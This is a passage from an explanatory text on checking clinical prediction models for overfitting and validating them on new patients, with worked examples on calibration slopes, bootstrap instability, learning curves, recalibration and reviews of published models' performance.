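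Researchers can assess a random forest's performance more fairly by predicting each patient's risk with only the trees that didn't train on that patient. In *Identifying Predictors of Inpatient Verbal Aggression in a Forensic Psychiatric Setting*, a forest's AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.60 with these out-of-bag predictions, and the researchers used only out-of-bag predictions from then on.

### A calibration slope below 1

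Overfitting makes predicted risks vary more than real ones. To check for this, researchers group patients by their predicted risk from internal validation and compare the average prediction in each group with the share who had the event. The table shows the expected pattern when predictions of exactly 10% are correct. The shrinkage formula gives a slope of 0.81 for the example cohort with 50 parameters.

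| Predicted risk | Observed risk, slope 0.81 | Observed risk, slope 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6% | 3.2% |
| 5% | 5.7% | 7.1% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 20% | 18% | 14% |
| 40% | 32% | 21% |
| 60% | 48% | 29% |

The apparent calibration slope, measured in the development data, cannot reveal overfitting in an unpenalised regression because it is always 1. If multiplying all the coefficients by 0.8 improved the match with those patients' outcomes, the fitting procedure would have produced the smaller coefficients. *Clinical and Echocardiographic Determinants of Moderate Heart Failure in Children* treats an apparent slope of 1.005 as a sign of excellent calibration, but the slope was 0.896 after bootstrap correction and 0.846 in leave-one-out cross-validation.

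A calibration slope near 1 in other patients can be due to chance, because small test sets give imprecise estimates. In *External validation of clinical prediction models*, Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021) simulated tests of a model that diagnoses deep vein blood clots. With about 100 events, the 95% confidence interval for the slope was 0.46 wide on average, and narrowing it to 0.2 took 531 events. In a test set of 900 patients from the example cohort, a model with a true slope of 0.81 would have an estimated slope of 0.9 or higher about one time in five.

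The true slope also varies between cohorts. Roughly 6% of cohorts like the example would produce a 50-parameter model with a true slope above 0.9, according to the approximate formula from Pavlou and colleagues.

Even a true slope of 1 doesn't guarantee good calibration. If a model predicts twice the true odds for every patient, the slope is still 1, but a patient with a true risk of 11% gets a prediction of 20%. Stevens and Poppe (2020), in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB) 2020*, found that 17 of 33 validation papers used the slope as their only measure of calibration.

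A low calibration slope does not always mean overfitting. When a model is tested at a new hospital, a low slope may instead reflect a different patient population or, as Van Calster and colleagues point out, features that the new hospital measures differently.

For a random forest, the calibration slope still shows whether predictions are too extreme or too moderate, but not whether the model is overfitted. In simulations by Barreñada and colleagues, median slopes ranged from 1.10 to 19.4 in training patients and from 0.45 to 2.34 in new patients, with almost no correlation between the two. When forests trained on 200 patients had a slope above 1 in new patients, training on 4,000 moved the slope even further from 1.

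### Predictions that change with the sample

A model can have a good AUC and slope while an individual patient's predicted risk depends heavily on who happened to be in the cohort. Riley and Collins propose a plot of this instability in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*. It uses the same bootstrap models as the optimism correction:

1. Record each patient's predicted risk from the original model.
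2. Use each of at least 200 bootstrap models to predict the risk of every patient in the original cohort.
3. Plot each patient's original prediction on the horizontal axis and all their bootstrap predictions on the vertical axis, and mark the middle 95%.

If the model is stable, the points form a narrow band around the diagonal. The average distance between the bootstrap and original predictions summarises the plot in one number.

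Riley and Collins applied this to data from 40,830 heart attack patients, 7% of whom died within 30 days, and to random subsets of those patients. Their models used seven real features, and some also included 20 columns of noise. The standard formula gave a minimum of 752 patients for seven features.

| Patients (deaths) | Candidate features | Method | Average distance | Example of one patient's range |
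|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,830 (2,851) | 7 | Logistic regression | 0.3 points | Very narrow |
| 752 (53) | 7 | Lasso | 1.9 points | 40% became 20% to 60% |
| 752 (53) | 27 | Lasso | 2.9 points | 30% became 10% to 60% |
| 752 (53) | 27 | Logistic regression | 3.8 points | 30% became 5% to 70% |
| 300 (21) | 7 | Logistic regression | 3 points | 50% became 10% to 80% |
| 752 (53) | 7 | Random forest, default settings | 4.7 points | 10% became 0% to 50% |

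Limiting the forest's trees to three levels cut its average distance to 1.9 points, the same as the lasso's. These averages look small because most patients had a low risk, and predictions varied much more for high-risk patients. Even with the recommended minimum sample size, the range of predictions for a patient with a 40% risk was too wide for many decisions.

Neural networks start from random weights, so fitting one twice to the same data can give different predictions. Refitting on fixed data separates this instability from the instability caused by the choice of patients. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, refitted networks and logistic regressions 100 times, first on new samples of 500 or 5,000 patients and then on fixed data with new random starts. For the networks, the random starts alone could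 change an individual's predicted risk about as much as a new sample did, although overall performance hardly changed.

Another measure is how often two refitted models disagree about treatment. If 70 of 100 models put a patient above the treatment threshold and 30 put them below, 42% of all pairs disagree. A wide range of predicted risks matters less when it stays on one side of the threshold. In *Predicting 7‐year‐olds mental health in the perinatal period*, a child with a predicted risk of 20% had a range of 10% to 30%, all above the 8% threshold for high risk.

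A narrow band can be falsely reassuring, since a model that gave everyone a risk of 10% would be almost perfectly stable and useless.

### How many patients support one prediction

The spread of a patient's bootstrap predictions can be turned into a number of patients. Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions*, define the effective sample size of a prediction as

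effective sample size = risk × (1 − risk) / variance of the predicted risk

A prediction's effective sample size is the number of patients with identical features whose observed event rate would be as uncertain as the prediction. For a child with a predicted risk of 20%, a range of 10% to 30% implies an SD of about 5 percentage points, so the effective sample size is 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.05², or 64 children.

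For an ordinary logistic regression, a typical value (strictly, the harmonic mean over the cohort) is the number of patients divided by the number of coefficients, including the constant. The example cohort gives 3,000 / 51, or about 59 patients per prediction. Cutting the model to 24 parameters raises this to 120.

Thomassen and colleagues fitted five kinds of model to 23,034 American heart attack patients, using the same 15 candidate features:

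| Model | Median effective sample size | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2,532 | 12 to 63,125 |
| Elastic net | 1,930 | 59 to 6,299 |
| XGBoost | 353 | 3 to 2,595 |
| Neural network | 193 | 2 to 942 |
| Random forest | 4 | 1 to 1,643 |

In 17,796 patients from other countries, all five models had an AUC of 0.82 or 0.83 and a calibration slope between 0.96 and 1.04, so these usual measures did not reveal these differences. For a patient with a 20% risk, the estimated risk has an SD of 20 percentage points when the effective sample size is 4, compared with 0.8 points when it is 2,532.

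Effective sample size assumes the model is correct. A regression that wrongly treats a curved effect as a straight line can have a large effective sample size and still be wrong for many patients. The estimates also depend on the type of bootstrap. In simulations, ordinary resampling made the random forest's values much too high and the neural network's too low. Thomassen and colleagues got better results by keeping the patients' features, drawing new outcomes from the fitted model's predicted risks and refitting the model to them. A low value for one patient may only mean that the cohort had few similar patients, not that the whole model is overfitted.

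### Features that come and go

If model building includes feature selection, researchers can also repeat the selection in perhaps 500 bootstrap samples and calculate how often each feature is kept. *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness* suggests comparing bootstrap models by the features they include. When selection depends on chance, few features appear in nearly every sample and many appear in 10% to 60% of samples.

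These percentages need careful reading. Suppose the researchers test uncorrelated features one at a time and keep those with p < 0.05. A feature's z-score in a bootstrap sample varies around its z-score in the original cohort with an SD of about 1, which gives the following:

| P-value in the original cohort | Share of bootstrap samples that keep the feature |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 5% |
| 0.32 | 17% |
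| 0.05 | 50% |
| 0.003 | 85% |
| 0.00006 | 98% |

A feature that barely qualified for the model drops out in half of the bootstrap samples. In this simple case, the selection frequency adds no information beyond the p-value, and keeping the features chosen in more than half of the samples would reproduce the original selection, with the same overfitting. A useless feature is selected in about 17% of bootstrap samples on average, rather than 5%, because resampling adds to the chance variation already in the cohort.

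Unstable selection of correlated features can falsely suggest overfitting. Near-duplicates such as haemoglobin and haematocrit may each be selected in about half of the bootstrap samples while the predictions barely change. Counting how often at least one of them is selected reveals this, as does an instability plot with little spread.

### Learning curves

A learning curve shows how performance changes with the number of patients. *The Ceiling Is in the Channel* (2026) describes a simple version, which refits the model to 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the training data and evaluates it the same way each time. If the test AUC is still clearly rising at the last step, the AUC from the full training data is a lower bound on what the features could achieve.

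For the example cohort, the earlier approximation gives these averages:

| Patients | Training AUC | AUC in new patients |
|---|---|---|
| 750 | 0.818 | 0.692 |
| 1,500 | 0.788 | 0.715 |
| 2,250 | 0.777 | 0.725 |
| 3,000 | 0.770 | 0.731 |
| 6,000 | 0.760 | 0.740 |

As the number of patients grows, the training AUC falls toward 0.75 and the test AUC rises toward it. A rising test AUC means that errors in the coefficients are still reducing the model's performance, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the reported AUC is too high. If both curves are flat and close together at a low AUC, adding patients won't help, and the researchers need better features.

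The last increase, from 2,250 to 3,000 patients, raises the AUC by only 0.006, which random variation could easily hide. The AUC curve would look flat even though the calibration slope is still only 0.81, so researchers should plot the calibration slope as well.

Legha, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential sample size calculations and learning curves safeguard the robust development*, developed a six-feature model of kidney injury in intensive care, adding 100 patients at a time. The bootstrap-corrected slope was 0.51 with 100 patients and 0.78 with 300, and reached 0.9 only with 1,100. The standard formula had given a sample size of only 342, because that calculation was based on an AUC of 0.78 and the features could reach only about 0.67. Individual predictions needed more patients to become stable. The average width of the 95% range for a patient's risk fell from 36 percentage points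 with 100 patients to 12 with 1,000, and meeting both of the study's targets for individual risks required 1,800.

A curve can also rise because the patients recruited later were easier to predict. Drawing the smaller samples at random, several times at each size, removes this effect and reduces chance variation.

### Shuffling the outcomes

The last check tests the researchers' whole procedure. They shuffle the outcomes among the patients, so that no feature can predict them, and rerun everything from the raw data, including filling in missing values, feature selection, tuning and internal validation. The validated AUC should average 0.5. If it is clearly higher, either information has leaked or the researchers selected something without correcting for it. Ambroise and McLachlan used this check to expose the flaw in gene selection.

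One shuffle is rarely enough to detect a leak. In the example cohort, the AUC from a single shuffle has an SD of about 0.02, and choosing the best ten of 50 features before cross-validation would raise the average AUC to 0.57, so one shuffle would usually reveal that leak. But with 300 patients and 30 events, the SD is about 0.06, and researchers need to average many shuffles to detect a small leak.

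Researchers also have to shuffle the diagnoses by person. If each person made ten voice recordings, all ten must receive the same new diagnosis. If the same person's recordings appear in both the training and test sets, a model that recognises voices will then still score far above chance, which reveals the leak. Shuffling the diagnosis of each recording separately would hide the leak, because a person's voice would no longer predict the diagnosis.

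Testing the modeling procedure on shuffled outcomes can't detect features recorded after the outcome. For example, a drug that doctors give only after diagnosing the event predicts the real outcomes very well but not the shuffled ones, so the AUC falls to 0.5 and the procedure passes the test.

Even without leakage, the training AUC on shuffled outcomes will be about 0.62 in the example cohort, as it was with 50 noise features. This is 0.12 above chance, but subtracting 0.12 from the real training AUC of 0.77 would give 0.65, far below the 0.73 expected in new patients, because a model fits noise differently when real signal is present. *The Ceiling Is in the Channel* likewise treats the excess from its own shuffled-outcome test as a warning, not a correction.

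| Sign | What it suggests | Common false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Training AUC well above validated AUC | Overfitting in a regression | Random forest, or a small test set |
| Validated calibration slope below 1 | Predictions too extreme | Different population, or too few events |
| Wide band in the instability plot | Too few patients for the method | Random starting weights |
| Low effective sample size | Little data behind that prediction | One unusual patient in a sound model |
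| Selected features keep changing | Selection driven by chance | Features that can replace each other |
| Test AUC still rising at full size | More patients would improve the model | Later patients easier to predict |
| Validated AUC above 0.5 on shuffled outcomes | Leakage or uncorrected selection | Too few shuffles |

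## Testing the model on new patients

Internal validation can't show how a model will perform at another hospital or in five years. To find out, researchers have to test it on new patients. Which causes of failure they can detect depends on where those patients come from.

### Later patients, other hospitals and live data

The test closest to the original setting uses patients from a later period at the same hospital. None of them influenced the model, so a drop in performance can reveal overfitting that a faulty internal validation missed, as well as changes over time. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes kidney injury models that another team built on patients admitted to American veterans' hospitals in 2003 and tested on admissions up to 2012. The AUC stayed around 0.75, but the models increasingly overestimated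 risk as the share of patients with kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%.

This design works best when the new patients arrive after the model is finished. If researchers instead divide an existing cohort by date, they must either build the model on old data that may not reflect current care or test it on a historical cohort, and Collins and colleagues advise against both.

Later patients at a hospital usually have the same scanners, laboratory and record system as earlier ones. Testing the model at other hospitals shows whether it depends on that equipment and those systems. One deep learning model for detecting hip fractures had an AUC of 0.78 on a random test set of X-rays. When researchers matched images with and without a fracture on patient characteristics such as age and recent falls, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched on hospital details such as the scanner model and the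 priority of the X-ray order, it fell to 0.52. Much of the original performance came from details that could easily differ at other hospitals.

Patients differ more when the model is tested in another country or care setting. In a study of ovarian tumour models at 17 centres in seven countries, 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at the other centres. Every model had a higher AUC at the cancer centres. Doctors may also record the same feature differently. Among 2,407 women with ovarian tumours, differences between clinicians accounted for about 20% of the variation in recorded hormone therapy, partly because the clinicians disagreed about what counted as hormone therapy.

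In silent running, the hospital's computer system calculates risks for patients as they arrive, but doctors don't see the results. This lets researchers check whether every feature is available when the model makes its prediction. Old records can hide delays, because a blood test result that took six hours to arrive looks the same in the database as one that took ten minutes.

| Test patients | Causes of failure the test can reveal | What it can't show |
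|---|---|---|
| Later period, same hospital | Overfitting, leakage between patients, changes in care | Dependence on local equipment and routines |
| Other hospitals | The above, plus differences in equipment, recording and referral | Performance in other health systems |
| Another country or care setting | The above, plus large differences in patients, event rates and definitions | Whether features arrive in time |
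| Silent running | Late or missing data, features recorded after the outcome | What happens once doctors act on the predictions |

### Leaving out one hospital at a time

If the development data already come from several hospitals, researchers can test how well the model transfers before they collect anything new. Internal-external cross-validation uses each hospital in turn as the test set. Suppose the example cohort comes from five hospitals, A to E:

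1. Set aside hospital A's 900 patients.
2. Build the model on the 2,100 patients at the other four hospitals, repeating every step that used the outcome.
3. Apply this model to hospital A and record its AUC, calibration intercept and calibration slope.
4. Do the same for hospitals B, C, D and E.
5. Pool the five results and report how much they vary.
6. Build the final model on all 3,000 patients.

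With invented results, the AUCs might look like this:

| Hospital left out | Patients | Events | AUC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 90 | 0.76 (0.71 to 0.81) |
| B | 750 | 75 | 0.75 (0.69 to 0.81) |
| C | 600 | 60 | 0.71 (0.64 to 0.78) |
| D | 450 | 45 | 0.73 (0.65 to 0.81) |
| E | 300 | 30 | 0.60 (0.49 to 0.71) |

A random-effects meta-analysis, which allows the true AUC to differ between hospitals, gives a pooled AUC of 0.72. The 95% interval for the average hospital is 0.66 to 0.79, but the prediction interval for a sixth hospital of the same kind is roughly 0.60 to 0.85. The prediction interval is so wide partly because the model performed badly at hospital E and partly because five hospitals are too few to estimate precisely how much the AUC varies. Data from more hospitals or practices would make that estimate more precise. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction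 models developed or validated using clustered data* describes an English heart failure study that used this method across 225 general practices with 871,687 people.

Researchers who permanently reserved hospital A for testing would have reported an AUC of 0.76, and those who reserved hospital E would have reported 0.60. Neither team would have known how unusual its result was, and both would have had fewer patients for building the model.

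Ordinary cross-validation can't replace this method, because it puts patients from every hospital in both the training and test folds. *Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models* (2026) compares predictions at known and new hospitals, using a model that estimates a separate baseline for each hospital. In ten-fold cross-validation, every test patient came from a hospital whose baseline the model had already estimated. The model had no baseline estimates for 20 other hospitals, so its predictions for the 626 stays there used only the shared features.

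*Generalisable prediction models for outcomes after lumbar spinal stenosis surgery* (Berg, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) shows how well the method can anticipate external results. The researchers used 31,908 operations in Norway to predict which patients would still have more than an acceptable level of disability a year after back surgery. They left out each of the four health regions in turn, then the private hospitals, and the pooled AUC across these held-out groups was 0.75. The final logistic regression, applied unchanged, had an AUC of 0.78 in 30,700 Swedish cases and 0.76 in 4,063 Danish ones. This was a fairly easy test of transfer, since all three registries collect data in similar ways and the researchers used only features available in all of them.

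Researchers can also use the method to build a model. *Developing more generalizable prediction models from pooled studies and large clustered data* (de Jong, Moons and colleagues, 2021) uses it to develop models that need less adjustment in each new setting. The left-out hospitals then influence the model, so their results are no longer a fair test of it.

### Running an external validation

The main steps of an external validation, which draw on guidance from Riley and colleagues, are:

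1. Freeze the model. Write down the intercept, the coefficients, any curve shapes and the rule for missing values before looking at the new outcomes.
2. Use computer code to apply the published equation to every new patient.
3. Calculate the AUC.
4. Calculate the calibration intercept and slope, and plot a smooth calibration curve.
5. Calculate the net benefit at treatment thresholds that doctors and patients chose beforehand.

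Each result needs a confidence interval. The calibration intercept is the constant in a logistic regression of the new outcomes on the log odds of the predicted risk, with the coefficient fixed at 1. Its ideal value is 0, and a negative value means the predicted risks are too high overall.

Many papers divide patients into ten groups by predicted risk and plot only the group averages. In the heart attack model with a slope of 0.72, nine of the ten groups had predicted risks below 20%. The top group averaged about 40%, so the plot had no points at higher risks, where the errors were largest. A smooth curve fitted to individual patients covers the whole range.

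A model can have a good calibration slope but a poor intercept. When Riley and colleagues tested a model that predicts breast cancer recurrence on 686 German patients, the slope was 1.10, close to the ideal of 1, but recurrences were 27% more common than predicted.

The formula for net benefit is

net benefit = (true positives − false positives × threshold / (1 − threshold)) / patients

Suppose doctors treat anyone with a predicted risk of at least 10%. In 3,000 new patients, the model selects 200 of the 300 who have the event and 900 of the 2,700 who don't. At this threshold, nine unnecessary treatments cancel out one useful one, so the net benefit is (200 − 900/9) / 3,000 = 0.033. This is equivalent to correctly treating 33 patients per 1,000 and no one unnecessarily. Treating everyone would give (300 − 2,700/9) / 3,000 = 0, the same as treating no one.

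A badly calibrated model can still be useful. At every threshold, using the heart attack model had a higher net benefit than treating everyone, and its net benefit was positive at thresholds up to 44%. The breast cancer model was no better than treating everyone at thresholds below 38%.

### How many patients the test needs

Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, simulated tests of a perfectly calibrated COVID-19 model in samples of 100 patients. For patients with a predicted risk below 5%, observed risks on the calibration curves ranged from about 0% to 30%. A common rule is to include at least 100 events and 100 non-events, or 200 of each for a calibration curve, but precision also depends on how widely the predicted risks are spread.

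Their alternative is to choose how narrow each confidence interval should be and calculate the number of patients that requires. For the ratio of observed to predicted events, the formula is

n = (1 − event rate) / (event rate × SE²)

SE is the target standard error of the logarithm of the ratio. In the running example, 10% of patients have the event. Knowing the overall risk to within 2 percentage points means knowing the ratio to within about 0.2, which requires an SE of 0.102:

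n = 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.102²) ≈ 870

The calibration slope usually needs more. Riley and colleagues give a formula that can be rearranged as

n = 1 / (SE² × A × V)

A is the average of risk × (1 − risk) over the new patients. V is the variance of their log odds, with each patient weighted by risk × (1 − risk). Riley and colleagues suggest assuming that the model is well calibrated, which is the cautious choice because it gives a larger sample. With an AUC of 0.73 and roughly normal log odds in each outcome group, A is about 0.083 and V about 0.69. An interval of ±0.15 for the slope requires an SE of 0.0765:

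n = 1 / (0.0765² × 0.083 × 0.69) ≈ 2,980

| Measure | Target 95% interval | Patients | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed / predicted events | ±0.2 | 870 | 87 |
| AUC | ±0.05 | 1,070 | 107 |
| Net benefit at 10%, as a share of the event rate | ±0.1 | 1,420 | 142 |
| Calibration slope | ±0.15 | 2,980 | 298 |

A proper test of this model therefore needs about as many patients as the researchers used to build it. If they expect 5% of patients to have missing data, they should recruit about 3,140.

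The number of patients needed varies a lot between models. The COVID-19 model needed only 949 patients, 408 of whom would have the event, to estimate the slope with the same precision. Patients with similar risks provide less information about the slope, so a hospital whose patients vary less in risk needs more of them. If researchers can only get an existing dataset, they can use the same formulas before paying for access to work out how precise the results will be.

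### Overfitting or a different population?

Suppose the 50-parameter model has an apparent AUC of 0.77, an internally validated AUC of 0.73 and an AUC of 0.68 at a new hospital. If the internal validation was sound, optimism accounts for 0.04 of the total fall of 0.09, and the other 0.05 needs another explanation.

Chance may explain some of the extra fall from 0.73 to 0.68. With 3,000 patients and 300 events at each hospital, the uncertainty in the difference is about ±0.04. If the new hospital had only 1,000 patients, the uncertainty would be about ±0.06, and the researchers could not be confident that there was any extra fall.

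The AUC may also fall in new patients because the case mix differs. Patients who resemble each other are harder to rank by risk, even if the model's coefficients are exactly right. *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies* (Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues, 2015) proposes two ways to compare the development and validation cohorts. One is to fit a logistic regression that predicts which cohort a patient came from, using the features and the outcome. If this "membership model" has an AUC near 0.5, the cohorts are alike. The other is to compare the mean and SD of the log odds that the prediction model gives patients in each cohort. A smaller SD in the validation cohort means its patients' risks are more alike, so the AUC should fall.

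They tested a model for diagnosing blood clots in the leg veins on three new cohorts:

| | Development | Cohort 1 | Cohort 2 | Cohort 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care setting | Primary | Primary | Primary | Secondary |
| Patients | 1,295 | 791 | 1,028 | 1,756 |
| Patients with a clot | 22% | 16% | 13% | 23% |
| AUC of membership model | – | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| AUC of prediction model | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
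| Calibration intercept | 0 | −0.52 | −0.05 | 0.64 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 1.12 |

Cohort 1 closely resembled the development patients, so it mainly tested reproducibility. The small fall in AUC could be mild overfitting or chance, but neither is a likely cause of the intercept of −0.52. Something outside the model made clots less common in that cohort. The AUC rose in cohorts 2 and 3 because the patients' risks varied more. It reached 0.85 in cohort 3 even though the predicted risks were clearly too low.

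Comparing SDs shows the direction of the case-mix effect but not its size. Vergouwe, Moons and Steyerberg (2010), in *External validity of risk models*, proposed benchmark values that separate the effect of case mix from that of incorrect coefficients. One benchmark is the AUC expected if the model were correct in the new patients. To estimate it, researchers calculate each new patient's predicted risk, draw an artificial outcome from that risk, measure the AUC and repeat this at least 100 times. The other is the AUC after refitting the coefficients to the new patients.

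Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, applied both benchmarks to a model that predicts death after brain injury. Its AUC was 0.71 in development, and fell to 0.68 in one of the 14 new cohorts and 0.69 in another, for different reasons. In the first cohort, the expected AUC was 0.69 and the refitted AUC was 0.68, so a narrower range of patients explained the fall. The second cohort's patients were more varied, and the expected AUC was 0.77. Refitting raised the AUC from 0.69 to 0.73, so the original coefficients did not suit these patients. The features also predicted death less well than the model implied, because the refitted AUC was still below 0.77.

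An unchanged AUC can hide weaker predictor effects in new patients. In one of Nieboer and colleagues' simulations, the AUC was 0.92 in both the development patients and the new ones. The new patients varied more, which would have raised the AUC to 0.96 if the predictors' effects had been as strong as in the development patients.

In the running example, the researchers need to shrink the coefficients before using the first benchmark. Without shrinkage, the predictions are too extreme, and outcomes simulated from them would give an expected AUC of about 0.77 even in the original population. Shrinking the coefficients by the slope from internal validation lowers the expected AUC to 0.73.

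Suppose the log odds of the shrunken model have an SD of 0.90 in the development population and 0.75 at the new hospital. The expected AUC there is then about 0.70. The fall breaks down as follows:

| Step | AUC | Fall | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent | 0.77 | | |
| After internal validation | 0.73 | 0.04 | Optimism |
| Expected at the new hospital if the model were correct | 0.70 | 0.03 | Narrower case mix |
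| Observed at the new hospital | 0.68 | 0.02 | Changed relationships, different measurements or chance |

The last 0.02 is too small to distinguish from chance even with 3,000 patients. If it were real, refitting the model might show whether the features have different relative effects at the new hospital, but only if the AUC rose by more than about 0.02. Refitting to a very large cohort would raise the AUC by that much even in the original population, from 0.73 to 0.75, because it would remove the errors in the original coefficients. The refitted model also needs its own correction for optimism.

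The calibration slope allows a similar comparison. If internal validation gave a slope of 0.81 and the unshrunk model has a slope of 0.80 at a new hospital with similar patients, overfitting is enough to explain why the slope is below 1. A slope of 0.50 would need another cause, unless internal validation missed some of the overfitting, for example by leaving out feature selection.

Researchers can also give more weight to new patients who resemble the development cohort, so that the weighted group has the original case mix. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, recommend this for checking whether a model still works for its original population. A drop in performance that remains after weighting suggests overfitting or a changed relationship between features and outcome, but researchers can't distinguish the two by weighting.

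If doctors will use the model at the new hospital, its performance on unusual patients there matters too. Azizmalayeri and colleagues also measure performance separately in patients who resemble the development cohort and those who don't. They judge resemblance with an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct patient records and reconstructs unfamiliar ones less accurately. Other hospitals can use the trained autoencoder to make the comparison without access to the original data. In Dutch data on deaths after heart valve replacement, performance was sometimes acceptable overall but poor in one of the groups.

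### Recalibrating and refitting

The right repair depends on what is wrong with the model. The smallest repair adds a constant, a, to every patient's log odds, and the next also multiplies them by a new slope, b:

corrected log odds = a + b × original log odds

| Repair | Numbers to estimate | What it can fix | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| New intercept | 1 | Risks too high or too low overall | Wrong spread, poor ranking |
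| New intercept and slope | 2 | The above, plus risks that are too extreme or too moderate | Poor ranking |
| Refit all coefficients | 51 in the example | Features with different effects in the new population | Features missing from the model |
| Refit and add features | More than 51 | Missing information | Overfitting if events are few |

*External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis* describes a model that predicts lung inflammation after radiotherapy. In 100 new patients, 25 of whom had the event, the model had an AUC of 0.72, a slope of 1.13 and an intercept of −1.04, so it mainly needed a new intercept. Correcting the intercept alone would change a predicted risk of 40% to about 19%, but with only 25 events, the correct risk could be anywhere from roughly 13% to 28%.

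Recalibration can turn a harmful model into a useful one. *Development of risk models of incident hypertension using machine learning* tested the American Framingham model for high blood pressure on participants in HUNT, a Norwegian health study. The model ranked people about as well as newly built ones but overestimated their risk so much that its net benefit was negative at higher thresholds. After a simple recalibration, its net benefit was close to that of the best new model. Recalibration still requires enough local events. In real data, Ebrahim found that recalibrating on 500 local patients largely corrected the effects of a changed event rate.

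Recalibration keeps the patients in the same order, so the AUC stays at 0.68. Improving the ranking requires re-estimating the coefficients. Refitting all 50 parameters on 300 events at the new hospital would cause the same overfitting as before and discard the information from the first cohort. If the features have similar effects at both hospitals, fitting one model to both cohorts is better. With 600 events, the expected slope rises from 0.81 to about 0.90. A separate intercept for each hospital can allow for different event rates.

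Patient data used to update a model in any way become development data, so researchers need internal validation or another set of patients to evaluate the updated model.

### Why no model is validated for good

Van Calster and colleagues argue that researchers should never call a model "validated", because patients and measurements differ between places and change over time. One good external result therefore describes only one setting at one time. In their example, a model for predicting death from COVID-19 was tested in 24 cohorts from 16 countries. Its pooled AUC was 0.77, but the prediction interval for a new cohort ran from 0.63 to 0.87. For the ratio of observed to predicted deaths, the interval ran from 0.23 to 1.89, so in a new hospital the model might predict about four times as many deaths as occur, or only about half as many.

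Calibration can also get worse for years while the AUC stays acceptable. EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, had an AUC between 0.79 and 0.85 in 317,292 British and Irish operations from 2001 to 2011. At the start, it predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, but 4.1% did. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, but 2.8% died. Surgeons were operating on higher-risk patients, and care had improved.

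Collins and colleagues think that a new model may not need external validation straight away if its development cohort was large and representative and its internal validation was sound. They and Van Calster's group object to journals that demand external validation in every development paper, because researchers may respond by choosing a convenient cohort or reporting only a favourable result. Van Calster and colleagues would rather see promising models tested in many places, then tested locally before each hospital adopts them and monitored afterwards.

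Monitoring a model gets harder once doctors act on its predictions. Suppose a model correctly predicts a 30% risk under usual care for each of 100 patients, and doctors respond with a treatment that halves that risk. About 15 patients will have the event instead of 30. The model will appear to overestimate risk, and recalibrating it to the new outcomes would make similar patients look safe enough to leave untreated.

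## Judging published models

Many published models come from cohorts that were too small for the number of features their developers tried. Tsegaye, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Larger sample sizes are needed when developing a clinical prediction model*, examined 36 machine learning studies in cancer from December 2022. Only one justified its sample size. Seventeen gave enough detail to calculate the minimum sample size for a regression model, and five met it. Three more had enough patients to estimate the overall risk but not to limit overfitting. The median shortfall was 302 events, about as many as the example cohort contains. Since machine learning methods usually need more data than regression, the true shortfall was probably larger.

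An earlier review, *Methodological conduct of prognostic prediction models developed using machine learning in oncology*, covered 152 models from 62 papers published in 2019. Regression models had a median of 8 events per predictor, and other machine learning methods had 3.4. Ensembles, which combine many models, had only 1.7, even though they need the most data.

Reviews from 2026 show similar problems in other specialties. In *Risk Prediction Models for New Vertebral Fracture After Vertebral Augmentation*, 13 studies had fewer than 10 events per variable, and AUCs in the training data ran from 0.648 to 0.990. *Systematic review of risk prediction models for catheter-associated urinary tract infection* found development AUCs of up to 0.993. One model's validation AUC of 0.888 was based on four events, so its margin of error is about ±0.2.

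Published ratios of events to features can hide a shortage of patients. *Identification of cognitive impairment in patients with hypertension* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 17 studies and lists at least 10 events per variable for each. But these figures match the number of events divided by only the features each study kept. One study had 232 patients, 151 of them with cognitive impairment. It tried 26 features and kept three, and dividing 151 by 3 gives the listed ratio of 50.3. The calculation should use the smaller group, the 81 patients without impairment, and all 26 features, which gives 3.1. Corrected this way, 13 of the 17 studies fall below 10, and the median is between 5 and 6.

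In *Etiological study of pulmonary infections following solid organ transplantation*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2026) also calculated events per variable using only the features they kept. Their training data had 72 events and their final model had 11 features, so they reported about 6.5 events per variable and called the sample size reasonable. Their table of patient characteristics lists 21 features, and if all 21 were candidates, the ratio was 3.4.

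### How far the AUC falls

Siontis, Tzoulaki and colleagues (2015), in *External validation of new risk prediction models is infrequent*, followed up 127 new models. They found external validations for only 32, and entirely different researchers had done the testing for only 22. The median change in AUC between development and external validation was −0.05. AUC fell by at least 0.03 in 19 models and did not rise by that much in any.

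A fall of 0.05 in AUC is close to the optimism of 0.04 expected in the example cohort, so overfitting could explain most of it. A different case mix or changes in care could also cause the fall, and a review of published AUCs can't separate these causes.

The largest comparison uses a registry of cardiovascular models at Tufts Medical Center in Boston. Venema, Wessler and colleagues (2021), in *Large-scale validation of the prediction model risk of bias assessment Tool (PROBAST)*, report that researchers had externally tested 556 of its 1,382 models, half of them only once. They measured each change as a share of the distance between the development AUC and 0.5, so a fall from 0.70 to 0.60 counts as a 50% loss. Across 1,147 tests with both AUCs, the median loss was 10.7%. The middle half of the results ran from a loss of 32.4% to a gain of 2.8%. The table applies the median losses to a model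 with a development AUC of 0.80:

| External patients | Tests | Median loss | AUC after the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,147 | 10.7% | 0.77 |
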